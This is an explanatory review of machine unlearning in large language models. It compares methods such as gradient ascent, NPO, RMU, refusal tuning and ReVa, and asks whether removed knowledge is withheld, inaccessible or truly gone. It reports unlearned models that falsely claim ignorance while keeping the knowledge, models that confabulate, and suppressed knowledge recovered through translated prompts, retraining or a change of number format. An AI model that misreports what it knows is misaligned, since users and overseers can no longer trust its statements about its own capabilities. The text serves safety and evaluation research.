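# How Unlearned Language Models Represent and Report the Absence of Removed Knowledge

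## Unlearning methods and three senses in which knowledge can be gone

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen material. In a large language model, which writes by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another, that material may be a private person's details, a copyrighted series of novels, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. A developer cannot find and delete the material as they could a database record, because training spreads what the model learns over billions of numerical weights. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that there is no clean way to find and remove the part of those weights that belongs to one document. Developers usually train the model a little further instead, to try to undo some of the earlier training.

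Privacy law first motivated research on unlearning, and copyright lawsuits and concerns about weapons followed later. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often interpret it as also covering models trained on that data, though this interpretation is still disputed.

When a user asks an unlearned model about the material it was meant to forget, the model may say that it does not know (abstention), give a fluent, confident and wrong answer (confabulation), or produce gibberish. None of these outputs shows whether the knowledge is gone from the weights.

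### The objective and the never-trained reference

Nearly every method starts from two collections of text. The forget set holds the material to remove, and the retain set holds material whose knowledge should survive. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, write the common objective as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\mathcal{L}_f(x,y;\theta)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_R}\left[\mathcal{L}_r(x,y;\theta)\right]$$

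where θ stands for the model's weights, x for a prompt, y for its answer, and $D_F$ and $D_R$ for the forget and retain sets. Further training lowers this sum. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss, $\mathcal{L}_f$. The retain loss, $\mathcal{L}_r$, is usually the ordinary training loss on the retain set, or a penalty for drifting away from the original model's predictions there, and λ sets how much it counts.

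Unlearning is judged against a never-trained reference, a model that went through the same training without the forget set. Training involves chance, so the same data yield a slightly different model on every run. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, therefore define exact unlearning as a procedure that yields models with the same probability distribution as retraining without the forget set. Approximate unlearning allows a small distance between the two distributions, either in the weights or in behaviour.

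A never-trained reference model is easy to build if the forget set is small and artificial. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to generate 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. No pretraining text mentions these people, so the researchers control the only source of knowledge about them. They fine-tune a model on all 200, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20. The reference is the same base model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

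One of the invented authors is Carmen Montenegro, who writes historical fiction. To check whether a model still favours this fact, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio. They take a paraphrase of the true answer ("Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction") and several false answers in the same form, such as one that names romance. The ratio is the average length-adjusted probability of the false answers divided by that of the true one. A value well below 1 means that the model still favours the truth, even if it outputs something else. They compute the ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference, and compare the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test's p-value is their measure of forget quality, and a value under 0.05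 counts as failure. With only two authors to forget, none of their four baseline methods got above 0.05. On the larger forget sets, some models reached a high forget quality but lost so much general ability that they were unusable.

Passing the test is still only limited evidence of unlearning, because the test compares one number per question. Two models could match on all those numbers and still differ in their internal states or in how fast they would relearn the authors.

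TOFU also shows why a score of zero is the wrong target. Before any fine-tuning, the language model Llama-2-7B already had a word overlap of 0.36 with the correct answers, which fine-tuning later raised to 0.98. It had not been trained on anything about these authors, so the initial overlap came from general knowledge of how such answers are written. A model can also match the reference perfectly and still confabulate, because the reference itself may not abstain. The reference is fine-tuned on confident answers about other authors, with no examples of abstention, so it is likely to answer a question about Carmen Montenegro in the same form, with a guessed genre.

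For knowledge that a model picked up in pretraining there is usually no reference at all. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call full retraining generally infeasible, because of the scale of the data and because outsiders cannot get at proprietary data sets. The most common test of this kind comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, who assembled 4,157 four-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Their forget set for the biology part, WMDP-Bio, is a collection of research papers behind the questions. Their unlearning method took Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% correct on WMDP-Bio to 29.3%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, slipped only from 58.5% to 57.0%. (Introductory virology, which nobody had asked it to forget, dropped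 sharply as well.)

Chance on four options is 25%, and studies use that figure as the goal in place of the score of a model that had never read the hazardous papers. Nobody has such a model to test, and it might well beat chance from general biology. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) notes the same contrast between TOFU, which has a retrained baseline, and WMDP, where the knowledge comes from general training. Yoon and colleagues conclude that WMDP measures suppression of a capability and cannot show equivalence to retraining.

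### What each method changes in the model

A language model turns each token it reads into a vector, a long list of numbers, and repeatedly revises that vector as it computes. These vectors are its activations. They differ from prompt to prompt and last only while the model runs, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. Anything the model computes from the name "Carmen Montenegro" can affect its answer only through the activations.

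The model revises each token's vector one layer at a time. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yamashita, Ito and colleagues, 2025) describes this computation as a running sum. Each layer adds two outputs to the current vector, first from an attention step that brings in information from earlier tokens, and then from a small network that works on each token's vector alone. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Training can therefore change the final probabilities a great deal while the middle layers compute mostly what they did before.

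Gradient ascent is the simplest method. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct answer; gradient ascent runs the same procedure backwards on the forget set. Its forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{GA}=\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x. The logarithm has no floor, so training can always lower the loss further. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show that the push stays at nearly full strength even on answers the model has already lost, and that the model soon collapses. Gibberish is the output to expect. Asked about an invented author's literary future, one of Maini and colleagues' models, which had gradient ascent plus a penalty for drift on the retain set, began a plausible sentence and then repeated the word "running".

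Penalising a model for predicting the text it should forget can also miss the intended knowledge. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) gives the example of a passage in which Harry introduces himself with the words "My name is". Penalising the next word, "Harry", affects how the model handles English introductions more than what it knows about the novels. And if training does make "Ron" less likely as the name of Harry's best friend, the most likely replacement is "Hermione", which still draws on knowledge of the novels.

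Negative preference optimization (NPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, keeps the penalty but bounds it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{ref}$ is the model before unlearning and β is a setting that the developer chooses. The gradient for each example is the same as in gradient ascent, but multiplied by $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_{ref}^\beta)$. This factor is 1 at the start, when the two models are identical. With β at 1, it drops to about 0.18 once an answer has fallen to a tenth of its original probability, and it keeps shrinking as the probability falls further. In the simplified setting of logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient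 ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

NPO with a retain loss is expected to produce confabulations. Zhang and colleagues found that their models answered TOFU's forget questions in fluent sentences that had the usual form but the wrong facts. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the sentence patterns while the forget loss removes the details. On WMDP-Bio, however, Gu and colleagues got abnormal, repetitive tokens from NPO.

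RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, leaves the output probabilities alone and works on the activations. Li and colleagues describe it under the name CUT. They run the original model on two prompts, one that calls it a novice at some topic such as bioterrorism and one that calls it an expert, and subtract the expert's activations from the novice's. Training then moves the activations on forget-set text along that difference. In the version that later papers call RMU the target is just a random direction u, scaled by a constant c:

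$$\mathcal{L}_{RMU}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\left[\lVert M_\theta(x)-c\,u\rVert^2\right]$$

with $M_\theta(x)$ for the activations at one chosen layer. The retain loss holds the activations on ordinary text (Li and colleagues use Wikipedia articles) close to their original values. Li and colleagues found it sufficient to update the chosen layer and the two before it. Every later layer keeps its old weights and receives, on the forbidden topic, a vector unlike those it met in training. Nothing in the loss specifies what words should come out. One would expect anything from smooth invention to nonsense, and Gu and colleagues report a fabricated description of Vioxx, a withdrawn painkiller, from an RMU model.

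Refusal tuning trains the model to give new answers to the questions in the forget set. Maini and colleagues pair these questions with 100 wordings of replies such as "I do not know the answer", and train on the pairs together with ordinary retain-set examples. The model is then expected to abstain, at least on questions that resemble the training ones. The loss has no term for the old answer, so that answer becomes less likely only to the extent that the new one displaces it. Refusals can also spread to other questions, as Zhang and colleagues observed in models of this type that claimed ignorance on common-sense questions.

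Eldan and Russinovich's method, answer substitution, also supplies new targets, but these look ordinary. For every token in the Harry Potter books, they estimate in two ways what a model that had never read the books would have predicted.

- They train a copy of the model further on the books, so that it sees Harry Potter everywhere. Tokens whose scores rise in this copy are the suspicious ones. The generic prediction comes from the original scores minus a multiple of that rise.
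- They have GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books, with bland replacements ("Hogwarts" becomes "Mystic Academy"), and record what the original model predicts after the translated text.

Then they fine-tune the model to give the combined generic predictions after the untranslated text. The original model gives "magic" a probability of 0.22 as the next word after "Harry Potter studies". After 120 steps, that probability is zero to four decimal places, and the probability of "the" has risen from 0.09 to 0.57. When asked who Harry Potter is, the unlearned model begins by calling him a British actor, writer and director. This confabulation is intended, because the training imitates a reference model that was never trained on the Harry Potter books and would also have had to guess. Gu and colleagues object that a plausible substitute misleads users more than an admission of uncertainty.

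Of these five methods, only refusal tuning trains the model to say that it doesn't know something. (Some variants produce the same reply by steering activations towards a state of refusal.) But the training pairs each question with a statement that the model doesn't know the answer, without checking whether it does. When training begins, the model knows Carmen Montenegro's genre, and the training rewards it for writing that it does not.

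### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Because outputs alone cannot settle whether knowledge is gone, researchers also train simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's activations. Li and colleagues fed WMDP questions to their unlearned models, recorded the activations at every layer, and trained a linear probe to pick the right option among four from these alone. They trained it on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. High accuracy on the test half would have meant that the activations still contained information about the right answers, even though the model no longer picked them, but the probe did only slightly better than chance. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the information may be in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or cannot learn to read from a few hundred questions. If a successful probe does equally well on a reference model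 that was never trained on the removed material, it has found general knowledge or a pattern in the questions.

A probe can find only what its builder trains it to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts without a question. It is a small network that takes in an activation vector a, rewrites it as a list of mostly zero values z, and rebuilds the original vector from that list:

$$z=\sigma(aW_{enc}+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat a=zW_{dec}+b_{dec}$$

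The autoencoder learns the matrices W and the offsets b, and the function σ sets weak values to zero. Few entries of z are active at once, so each tends to correspond to something a person can name. Researchers call these entries latents or features. Yamashita and colleagues, for instance, look for latents that are active on names the model knows and inactive on made-up ones. Researchers fit an autoencoder to the activations of one model. Unlearning may change those activations, in which case an inactive latent could mean either that the feature is gone or that the autoencoder no longer fits the activations.

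### Withheld, inaccessible, removed

Suppose developers have tried to make a model unlearn the fact that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, and the model no longer answers correctly when asked about it directly. The model could be in any of three different states.

The fact may be withheld, meaning that the model does not output it in reply to the plain question but does in reply to some other prompt or trigger. That prompt might be a paraphrase, a translation, or a multiple-choice version of the question. For example, *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the Harry Potter model, when asked in Russian, correctly named Harry Potter as a character from J.K. Rowling's novels.

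The fact may be inaccessible, meaning that no prompt anyone has tried gets "historical fiction" out of the model more often than guessing would, but the weights still carry information about it. A probe might read the genre from the activations on her name. Fine-tuning the model on facts about other forgotten authors, without mentioning her, might also bring her genre back. If researchers trained on the fact itself, the never-trained reference model would learn it too, so only a difference in learning speed would be evidence that the information remained.

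Alternatively, the fact may be removed. In that case, no test can distinguish the unlearned model from a reference model that was never trained on the fact, even if the test involves further training. The unlearned model guesses her genre correctly about as often as the reference model does, a probe does no better on it than on the reference model, and both models take equally long to learn the answer.

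Prompting distinguishes withheld knowledge from inaccessible knowledge. One prompt that elicits the knowledge is enough to show that it was withheld, unless a reference model never trained on the forget set does equally well by luck. Distinguishing inaccessible from removed knowledge requires probes and further training, with the same steps applied to the reference model. "Suppression" covers both withheld and inaccessible knowledge, and "residual knowledge" is the information about the forget set that remains in the activations or weights.

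Some of these labels are less certain than others. Knowledge counts as inaccessible only relative to the prompts someone has tried, and if a new prompt elicits it, the label changes to withheld. Removal is a claim about every possible test, so experiments can refute it but never fully confirm it. Maini and colleagues cite an earlier result by Thudi and colleagues that in certain scenarios unlearning cannot be audited even with a complete record of the training. Without a reference, as with WMDP, experiments can show at most that several attempts to recover the knowledge failed.

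Published papers do not share this vocabulary. Eldan and Russinovich say they "effectively erase" the model's ability to recall the books, but the Russian prompt shows that the knowledge was withheld, in the terms used here. The survey *SoK* (2025) classifies methods by intention and counts gradient ascent among those that aim at removal. Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent as suppression because it acts on output probabilities and does not guarantee a model equivalent to a retrained one. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026), a study of image classifiers, examines whether features of the forgotten class survive in the intermediate layers. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) explicitly claims only to suppress a feature's output, not to provide certified removal of training examples. Yamashita and colleagues define forgetting as a state in which the activations on a name look like those on an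 unknown name. This definition concerns representation and does not require a retrained model.

Bogen and colleagues use "removal" for retraining without the data. They caution that even a model retrained without a single copyrighted image of Spiderman might still draw something very like Spiderman by generalising from other material. Removing documents may therefore leave a fact in place if other documents also support it. TOFU avoids this problem only because its fictitious authors appear in no other documents.

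### What a model says, what it represents, what it can report

Three questions about an unlearned model are easy to confuse. The first is whether it outputs an abstention, a confabulation or gibberish when a user asks for Carmen Montenegro's genre. The second is whether its activations still represent her genre, and whether they mark her as somebody it knows. The third is whether it can report that its knowledge was altered.

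The answers can differ. After refusal tuning, a model may answer "I do not know" even though a probe can read the genre from its activations. After answer substitution, it may describe her as a romance novelist with no internal sign of doubt. Even a true "I do not know" would not report that the model was altered, because it describes only what the model lacks now and not how the lack arose. The never-trained reference also lacks the fact, though nobody has altered it. None of the five methods trains a model to distinguish these situations.

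If a model could detect from its own internal state, more accurately than the reference, that someone had removed its knowledge of Carmen Montenegro, that accuracy would distinguish it from the reference. The removal would therefore be incomplete under the strict standard. The model would not need to retain the fact about her genre to detect the removal, since damage left by the unlearning procedure might be enough.

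## What unlearned models say when asked about removed knowledge

In TOFU, the fictional author Evelyn Desmet was born in Brussels. In *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) used several methods to make Llama-2-7B forget such facts, then compared the models' answers about her birthplace. After gradient ascent with a retain loss, the model produced a fragment about "a lonely survivor on a post-apocalyptic earth". The NPO model answered "everybody". With ULD, which subtracts the scores of a small helper model trained on the forget set, the model answered London. With attention shifting, their own method, it answered "Nobody knows."

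The same unlearning method can produce different kinds of answers. Zhang and colleagues' NPO models confabulated in fluent sentences on TOFU, while Tan and colleagues' NPO model gave that single odd word. RMU led to a fluent, made-up description of Vioxx on WMDP-Bio. But when Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, applied RMU to a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on TOFU and asked what the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, another invented author, does for a living, the model answered with a string of stray words and numbers.

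Newer kinds of model fail in other ways. Diffusion language models fill in blanked-out tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right, and the unlearning method in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) typically makes them return an empty answer. In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) tested a version of RMU adapted to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The working broke down on 95–100% of forget-set prompts. In the paper's example, it gets stuck in a repeating loop and the model never reaches an answer.

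A score that only checks for the right answer counts any other output as successful unlearning. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a gradient-ascent model that replies to everything by repeating the word "always", including questions about the retain set and world facts. On a forget-set question, its reply has a word overlap of 0.00 with the correct answer, and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.00.

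### Refusals, and whether they survive a second question

Gu and colleagues measured these outcomes separately. They compared nine methods on WMDP-Bio, mostly with Zephyr-7B. Five belong to the gradient-ascent family, including NPO and its variant SimNPO. Another three disrupt the model's computation on the topic: RMU; BLUR, an extension of RMU designed to better preserve retained knowledge; and ME+GD, which trains the model towards giving every possible next token equal probability on the forget set. The ninth, IDK+AP, is a form of refusal tuning.

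ME+GD and IDK+AP both come from *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). To keep the model from refusing questions it should still answer, IDK+AP adds a loss on the retain set that makes a refusal less likely and the original answer more likely. Yuan and colleagues used refusal tuning, with and without this loss, to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse questions about real people it knew well. On questions about other people, the model's combined score fell from 0.61 to zero without the loss and to 0.53 with it.

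For their own IDK+AP model, Gu and colleagues had a language model turn the WMDP-Bio papers into questions, which they paired with ten refusals. One of these, "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism," declines to answer without claiming ignorance. In their measurements, they count both this kind of response and claims of ignorance as refusals.

They then gave each model about 1,200 WMDP questions to answer in free text, without answer options. The refusal rate is the share of answers in which a pattern-matching program finds a phrase such as "I don't know" or "unable to answer". They checked the program against GPT-4.1-mini's labels on 4,000 answers. The program found 90.6% of the refusals and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers.

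For every refusal, they followed up with: "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" The model had to reply yes or no. A "yes" or a fresh refusal counts as holding firm. Consistency is the share of first refusals that hold, and multiplying it by the refusal rate gives the share of all questions that the model refuses in both rounds:

$$\text{two-round rate}=\frac{\text{refused at first}}{\text{all questions}}\times\frac{\text{refused both times}}{\text{refused at first}}$$

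| Model (Zephyr-7B) | Refuses at first | Refuses in both rounds | Share of refusals that hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 1.53% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% | 14% |
| BLUR | 8.76% | 6.64% | 76% |
| ME+GD | 3.58% | 3.10% | 87% |
| RMU, then refusal tuning | 63.41% | 26.17% | 41% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% | 75% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% | 98% |

RMU lowers multiple-choice accuracy to near chance, but the model abstains no more than it did before. The abstention rates of 1.36% and 1.85% are both below the program's false-alarm rate, so it is unclear whether either model refuses anything.

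Refusal tuning after RMU changes the model's first answer far more than its second. Out of 1,000 questions, the tuned model initially refuses about 634, then drops the refusal on 372 of them and keeps it on 262. With ReVa, Gu and colleagues' own method, the model initially refuses 609 and keeps the refusal on 454.

Backing down is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it may seem. The follow-up is a yes-or-no question, so a model that backs down claims to know the answer without giving it. Because RMU had already removed most of this model's ability to pick the right option, many of its reversals probably don't reflect hidden knowledge. The measure is also biased in the other direction, since a model that tends to answer "yes" would look consistent.

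IDK+AP barely changes multiple-choice accuracy when it is used without RMU first. A second model (Llama-3-8B in the results heading, Qwen3-8B in the text) refused 15.01% of the free-text questions after IDK+AP alone, and about a third of those refusals held. Its multiple-choice accuracy was 70.70%, against 71.09% before unlearning, so it was withholding knowledge it still had. The likely reason is that refusal tuning raises the probability of a refusal but has little effect on the probability of the original answer, as Yuan and colleagues found in their own experiments.

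### How ReVa produces more stable refusals

Gu and colleagues suspected that refusal tuning only teaches a model to say "I don't know" to certain wordings of a question, so the model stops saying it when the question is reworded. ReVa (refusal-vector alignment) trains the model's activations instead of its words. It starts with a model that has already been through RMU and has two stages.

First they record how that model represents a refusal internally. They write 20 questions that no model could answer, such as how many neurons there are in the brain of one particular John Smith from Springfield, Illinois, and give the model a long instruction to admit uncertainty and never make anything up. They save the activations at every layer at the last token before the answer begins, then average them over the 20 questions to get one vector r per layer.

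Then they train on the biology forget set with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{ReVa}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\left[\frac{1}{L(x)}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert M_\theta(t;x)-c\,r\rVert^2\right]$$

where L(x) is the number of tokens in the text x and $M_\theta(t;x)$ is the activation at token t. This is the RMU loss with the random direction u replaced by r. A heavily weighted retain loss on Wikipedia text protects everything else. Layer 18 of 32 worked best as the target. Training took about six minutes on two GPUs, compared with three and a half hours for IDK+AP.

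Multiple-choice accuracy stayed low afterwards, at 30.56%, and general knowledge did not decline. In a longer test, Gu and colleagues asked up to five rounds of paraphrased questions. The refusal rate fell from 63.98% in the first round to 25.49% in the fifth, an average relative drop of about a fifth per round.

The procedure does not check whether the model has a given fact. The vector comes from questions the model cannot answer, but the training then attaches it to any text from the biology corpus, so the refusals depend on the topic. One control result is hard to explain this way. When Gu and colleagues skipped RMU and applied the same kind of training to the original model, it refused only 2.43% of questions and kept an accuracy of 64.73%. They conclude that the old features have to be scrambled first.

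The refusals also do not carry over to multiple-choice questions. When "I don't know" is one of the options, the ReVa model picks it less than 8% of the time.

### The "I don't know" option and its control

That last figure comes from a test in which Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, E, "I don't know", to each WMDP-Bio question. The gradient-ascent methods would appear to produce the most abstention if it were measured only by how often a model picks E. After unlearning with NPO, the second model picked E on 71.01% of the questions.

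A control experiment kept option E in place but replaced its text with an unrelated sentence, such as "I like the weather in California." A model that picks E because of its text should then stop picking it. The original model mostly stopped, with its rate of choosing E falling from 12.14% to 2.36%. The NPO model chose the unrelated sentence 71.12% of the time.

Models could still have been choosing the extra option because it came last, so Gu and colleagues also placed it at random among the five positions. A model that guesses blindly would then pick it 20% of the time, whatever its text.

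| Model | Picks "I don't know" | Picks the unrelated sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.87% | 3.69% | 6.18 |
| IDK+AP | 22.36% | 19.61% | 2.75 |
| RMU | 18.32% | 15.51% | 2.81 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 19.71% | 17.88% | 1.83 |
| NPO | 19.24% | 17.65% | 1.59 |
| SimNPO | 20.77% | 19.87% | 0.90 |

The NPO model's strong preference for E disappears, so the preference was for the letter or the position, not the meaning. The original model best distinguishes "I don't know" from the weather sentence, even though no knowledge was removed from it. Every unlearned model picks "I don't know" more often than the original does, but its use of the weather sentence increases even more. On a test of roughly 1,200 questions, gaps of one or two percentage points could be sampling noise.

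Refusal tuning after RMU also makes these choices sensitive to the layout of the questions. When Gu and colleagues varied the layout, for instance by using lowercase letters or adding a line break, the share of "I don't know" choices had a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, compared with 1 for the original model.

To find out where the preference for E came from, they looked at the first token of the answer, which decides the choice. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability:

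$$H(p)=-\sum_{y}p(y)\log p(y)$$

This entropy, summed over the whole vocabulary, is zero if one token has all the probability and log 4, about 1.39, if four letters are equally likely and nothing else is possible. A model that had lost only the fact should spread its probability across the letters. The gradient-ascent models instead had extremely low entropy. They put nearly all of their probability on a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant ones, and made the correct answer much less likely. When the extra option was always E, they therefore tended to avoid A–D.

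Gu and colleagues attribute this to the loss function. A model can make the old answer less likely by lowering that token's score or by raising the scores of unrelated tokens, and they argue that an unbounded penalty lets this continue indefinitely. Their argument holds for gradient ascent but not for NPO, to which they also apply it, because NPO bounds the penalty. A simpler explanation for the NPO result is that the model they downloaded was already badly damaged. It answered 53 general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 1,591 for the original model, and failed their instruction-following test completely. A model trained with a gentler run of NPO might have behaved differently on the option test.

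### Knowledge holes

This kind of damage can also affect answers to harmless questions near the forgotten topic, and ordinary benchmarks may miss it. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just et al., 2025) defines a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly, even though the forget set does not contain the answer.

They searched for holes in two ways. First, a language model picked keywords from the forget set and wrote harmless questions around them. For example, a text on how to mix a bomb might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. Second, they trained another language model by trial and error to write questions on any subject, and rewarded it most when a valid question drew gibberish from the unlearned model. A judge model scored all answers from 1 to 10.

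RMU was applied to Zephyr-7B, with WMDP-Bio as the forget set. The other three methods were applied to Mistral-7B, with a forget set of 50 harmful exchanges about drugs, weapons and similar subjects. The original models never scored 1, the lowest score, on the keyword questions. After unlearning, the share of answers scoring 1 rose to 31.7% for NPO, 45.7% for RMU and 75.2% for gradient ascent with a penalty for drift. The RMU model could not give a coherent answer about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry, although its MMLU score had barely changed.

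On the questions from the trained search, 98.7% of the RMU model's answers (74 of 75) scored a 1. The original model had no trouble with the same questions, averaging 7.7. Because the search kept only questions that had already made the RMU model fail, the result shows that such failures exist but not how often an ordinary user would encounter one. The keyword questions are a better guide to that, since Ko and colleagues wrote them without looking at the unlearned model's responses.

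Repairs were only partly successful. Ko and colleagues took a model unlearned with a mixture of gradient ascent and random answers, and retrained it to match the original model on the harmless questions they had found. Afterwards, no keyword question scored a 1, but the share of harmful answers on the original topic rose from zero to 90%. Because the retraining used only harmless questions, the earlier unlearning had probably suppressed the harmful material without removing it. They also tried adding the failed questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning from the start. This kept harmful answers at zero, but each round created new knowledge holes. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of the same problem in models that also take images.

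Unlearning can also make a model confabulate about facts it was meant to retain. Yuan and colleagues asked a model unlearned with NPO how many novels Yevgeny Grimkov, an author in the retain set, has published. The model answered five instead of the correct nine, and added a list of titles that soon began to repeat. A gibberish or invented answer therefore doesn't show that anyone meant to remove that fact.

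### Attention shifting

Tan and colleagues designed attention shifting to avoid invented answers without badly damaging the rest of the model. It acts on the attention step, where the model gives each earlier token a weight and the weights add up to 1. In a sentence about an author's father who works as a hairdresser, the model tends to give a lot of weight to "father" and "hairdresser".

The method first estimates how important each token is, by masking it and measuring how much the entropy of the model's prediction changes. For texts in the forget set, it then computes new target weights in which the important tokens count for less:

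$$\hat a_{ij}=\frac{a_{ij}\,(1-\lambda m_j)}{\sum_k a_{ik}\,(1-\lambda m_k)}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token i to token j, $m_j$ is 1 for important tokens and 0 for the rest, and λ sets the strength of the suppression. If the important tokens together have a weight of 0.6 and λ is 0.9, their share drops to 0.06/0.46, or about 0.13, and the rest goes to neutral words. Small added modules with about 12 million parameters learn to reproduce these targets. On retained texts, a second loss slightly strengthens attention to the important tokens.

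GPT-4 judged the answers on TOFU and found no reproduced facts or confabulations. When Tan and colleagues reworded the questions or added noise to them, 5% to 7% of the answers were confabulations. Accuracy on the other authors and on general knowledge stayed close to the original level.

A model can have a confabulation rate of zero without abstaining every time, because the judge counted an answer as a confabulation only if it was wrong and made sense, which excludes gibberish. One of the sample answers starts with "Jaime was born on" and then becomes garbled. Even the answer "Nobody knows" is worded as a claim about everybody, and no term in the loss trains the model to abstain. Tan and colleagues describe their result as suppression of behaviour and accept that traces may survive inside the model.

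### What a never-trained reference answers

Attention shifting scored 0.17 on forget quality, TOFU's measure of how closely a model matches the never-trained reference. ULD, the method that placed Desmet's birth in London, scored 0.89. Tan and colleagues reply that matching the reference is the wrong aim where invented answers do harm. Their argument holds only if the reference itself invents answers, and two studies of its free-text output show that it does.

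Yuan and colleagues tested a reference model, Llama-2-7B fine-tuned only on the TOFU authors outside the forget set, on the forget-set questions. GPT-4o classified 74% of its answers as confabulations. When asked what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents do, the reference model answered that her father was a renowned makeup artist and her mother a research scientist. In the data set, her father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed.

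Kim and colleagues looked for correct details instead. Their reference model, built on Llama-3.1-8B and never trained on these facts, gave specific matching information on 23.75% of the direct questions, compared with 98.25% for the model trained on all the authors. For example, it correctly said that one author sometimes writes historical fiction and that nobody has adapted another's books for the screen. The invented biographies resemble each other, so a model trained on most of them can guess a fair amount about the rest.

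These two percentages come from different models and judges, so they should not be added, but together they suggest that abstention is rare.

By this standard, most unlearned models suppress too much. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the NPO model gave matching details on 8.5% of the direct questions, the RMU model on 4%, and a model trained to prefer refusals on 1.5%, all well below the reference. Yoon and colleagues point out that refusing every question can nearly eliminate word overlap with the true answers while making the model's responses less like those of a retrained model.

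Kim and colleagues also measured how probable each model's answers are according to the reference, as an average per token over the first 15 tokens. The reference's own answers scored 0.86. Answers from the model that had not unlearned anything scored 0.12, those from NPO 0.05, those from the refusal-trained model 0.013 and those from RMU 0.0001. By this measure, unlearning took the answers further from the reference than they had been at the start. (The reference naturally finds its own wording likely, so the comparison among the other models matters more.)

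For WMDP-Bio, there is no reference model that was never trained on the removed knowledge, so there are no data on how such a model would respond. The original model's refusal rate of 1.85% can't be used instead, because that model knows many of the answers. A model never trained on the material might guess, or it might abstain when it meets unfamiliar terms, as chat models learn to do in later training. Gu and colleagues' refusal rates therefore measure how unlearned models behave, but not how close any of them comes to real removal.

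### The same answer from different internal states

REDaCT, Maccoby and Wang's method, leaves the model's weights unchanged, so they still contain all of the knowledge. A small classifier checks each sentence of the model's reasoning. When it finds a fact the model is supposed to forget, the system cuts the text off and inserts a learned vector that steers the continuation towards a refusal. When asked what led the invented author Kalkidan Abera to write about health, the system replies that it doesn't know. It gave a coherent refusal to every forget-set question.

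Gibberish is just as ambiguous. The gradient-ascent models produce it with very low entropy, because they put almost all their probability on a few odd tokens. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that raises entropy on the forget set so that no token stands out, and it also sometimes produces gibberish. A user could not tell from the text whether the model's probability was concentrated on a few tokens or spread across thousands. The paper adds that a filter could easily replace such strings with "I don't know", in which case the wording of the abstention would come from the filter.

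The number format of an unlearned model's weights can change its answer. *ReLearn* (2025) asked models to complete a sentence about where a man named Sven Eriksson lives, after unlearning meant to remove his address. In one 16-bit format, a model unlearned with gradient ascent wrote the word "at" 128 times. In another 16-bit format, which rounds the weights slightly differently, it gave his street, house number and city.

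## How models mark something as unknown, and whether unlearning produces that mark

An unlearned model that answers "I don't know" may still hold the fact, so researchers have looked inside models for a signal that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They first found such signals using names that a model had never learned, and later checked whether unlearning produces them too.

### Latents for known and unknown names

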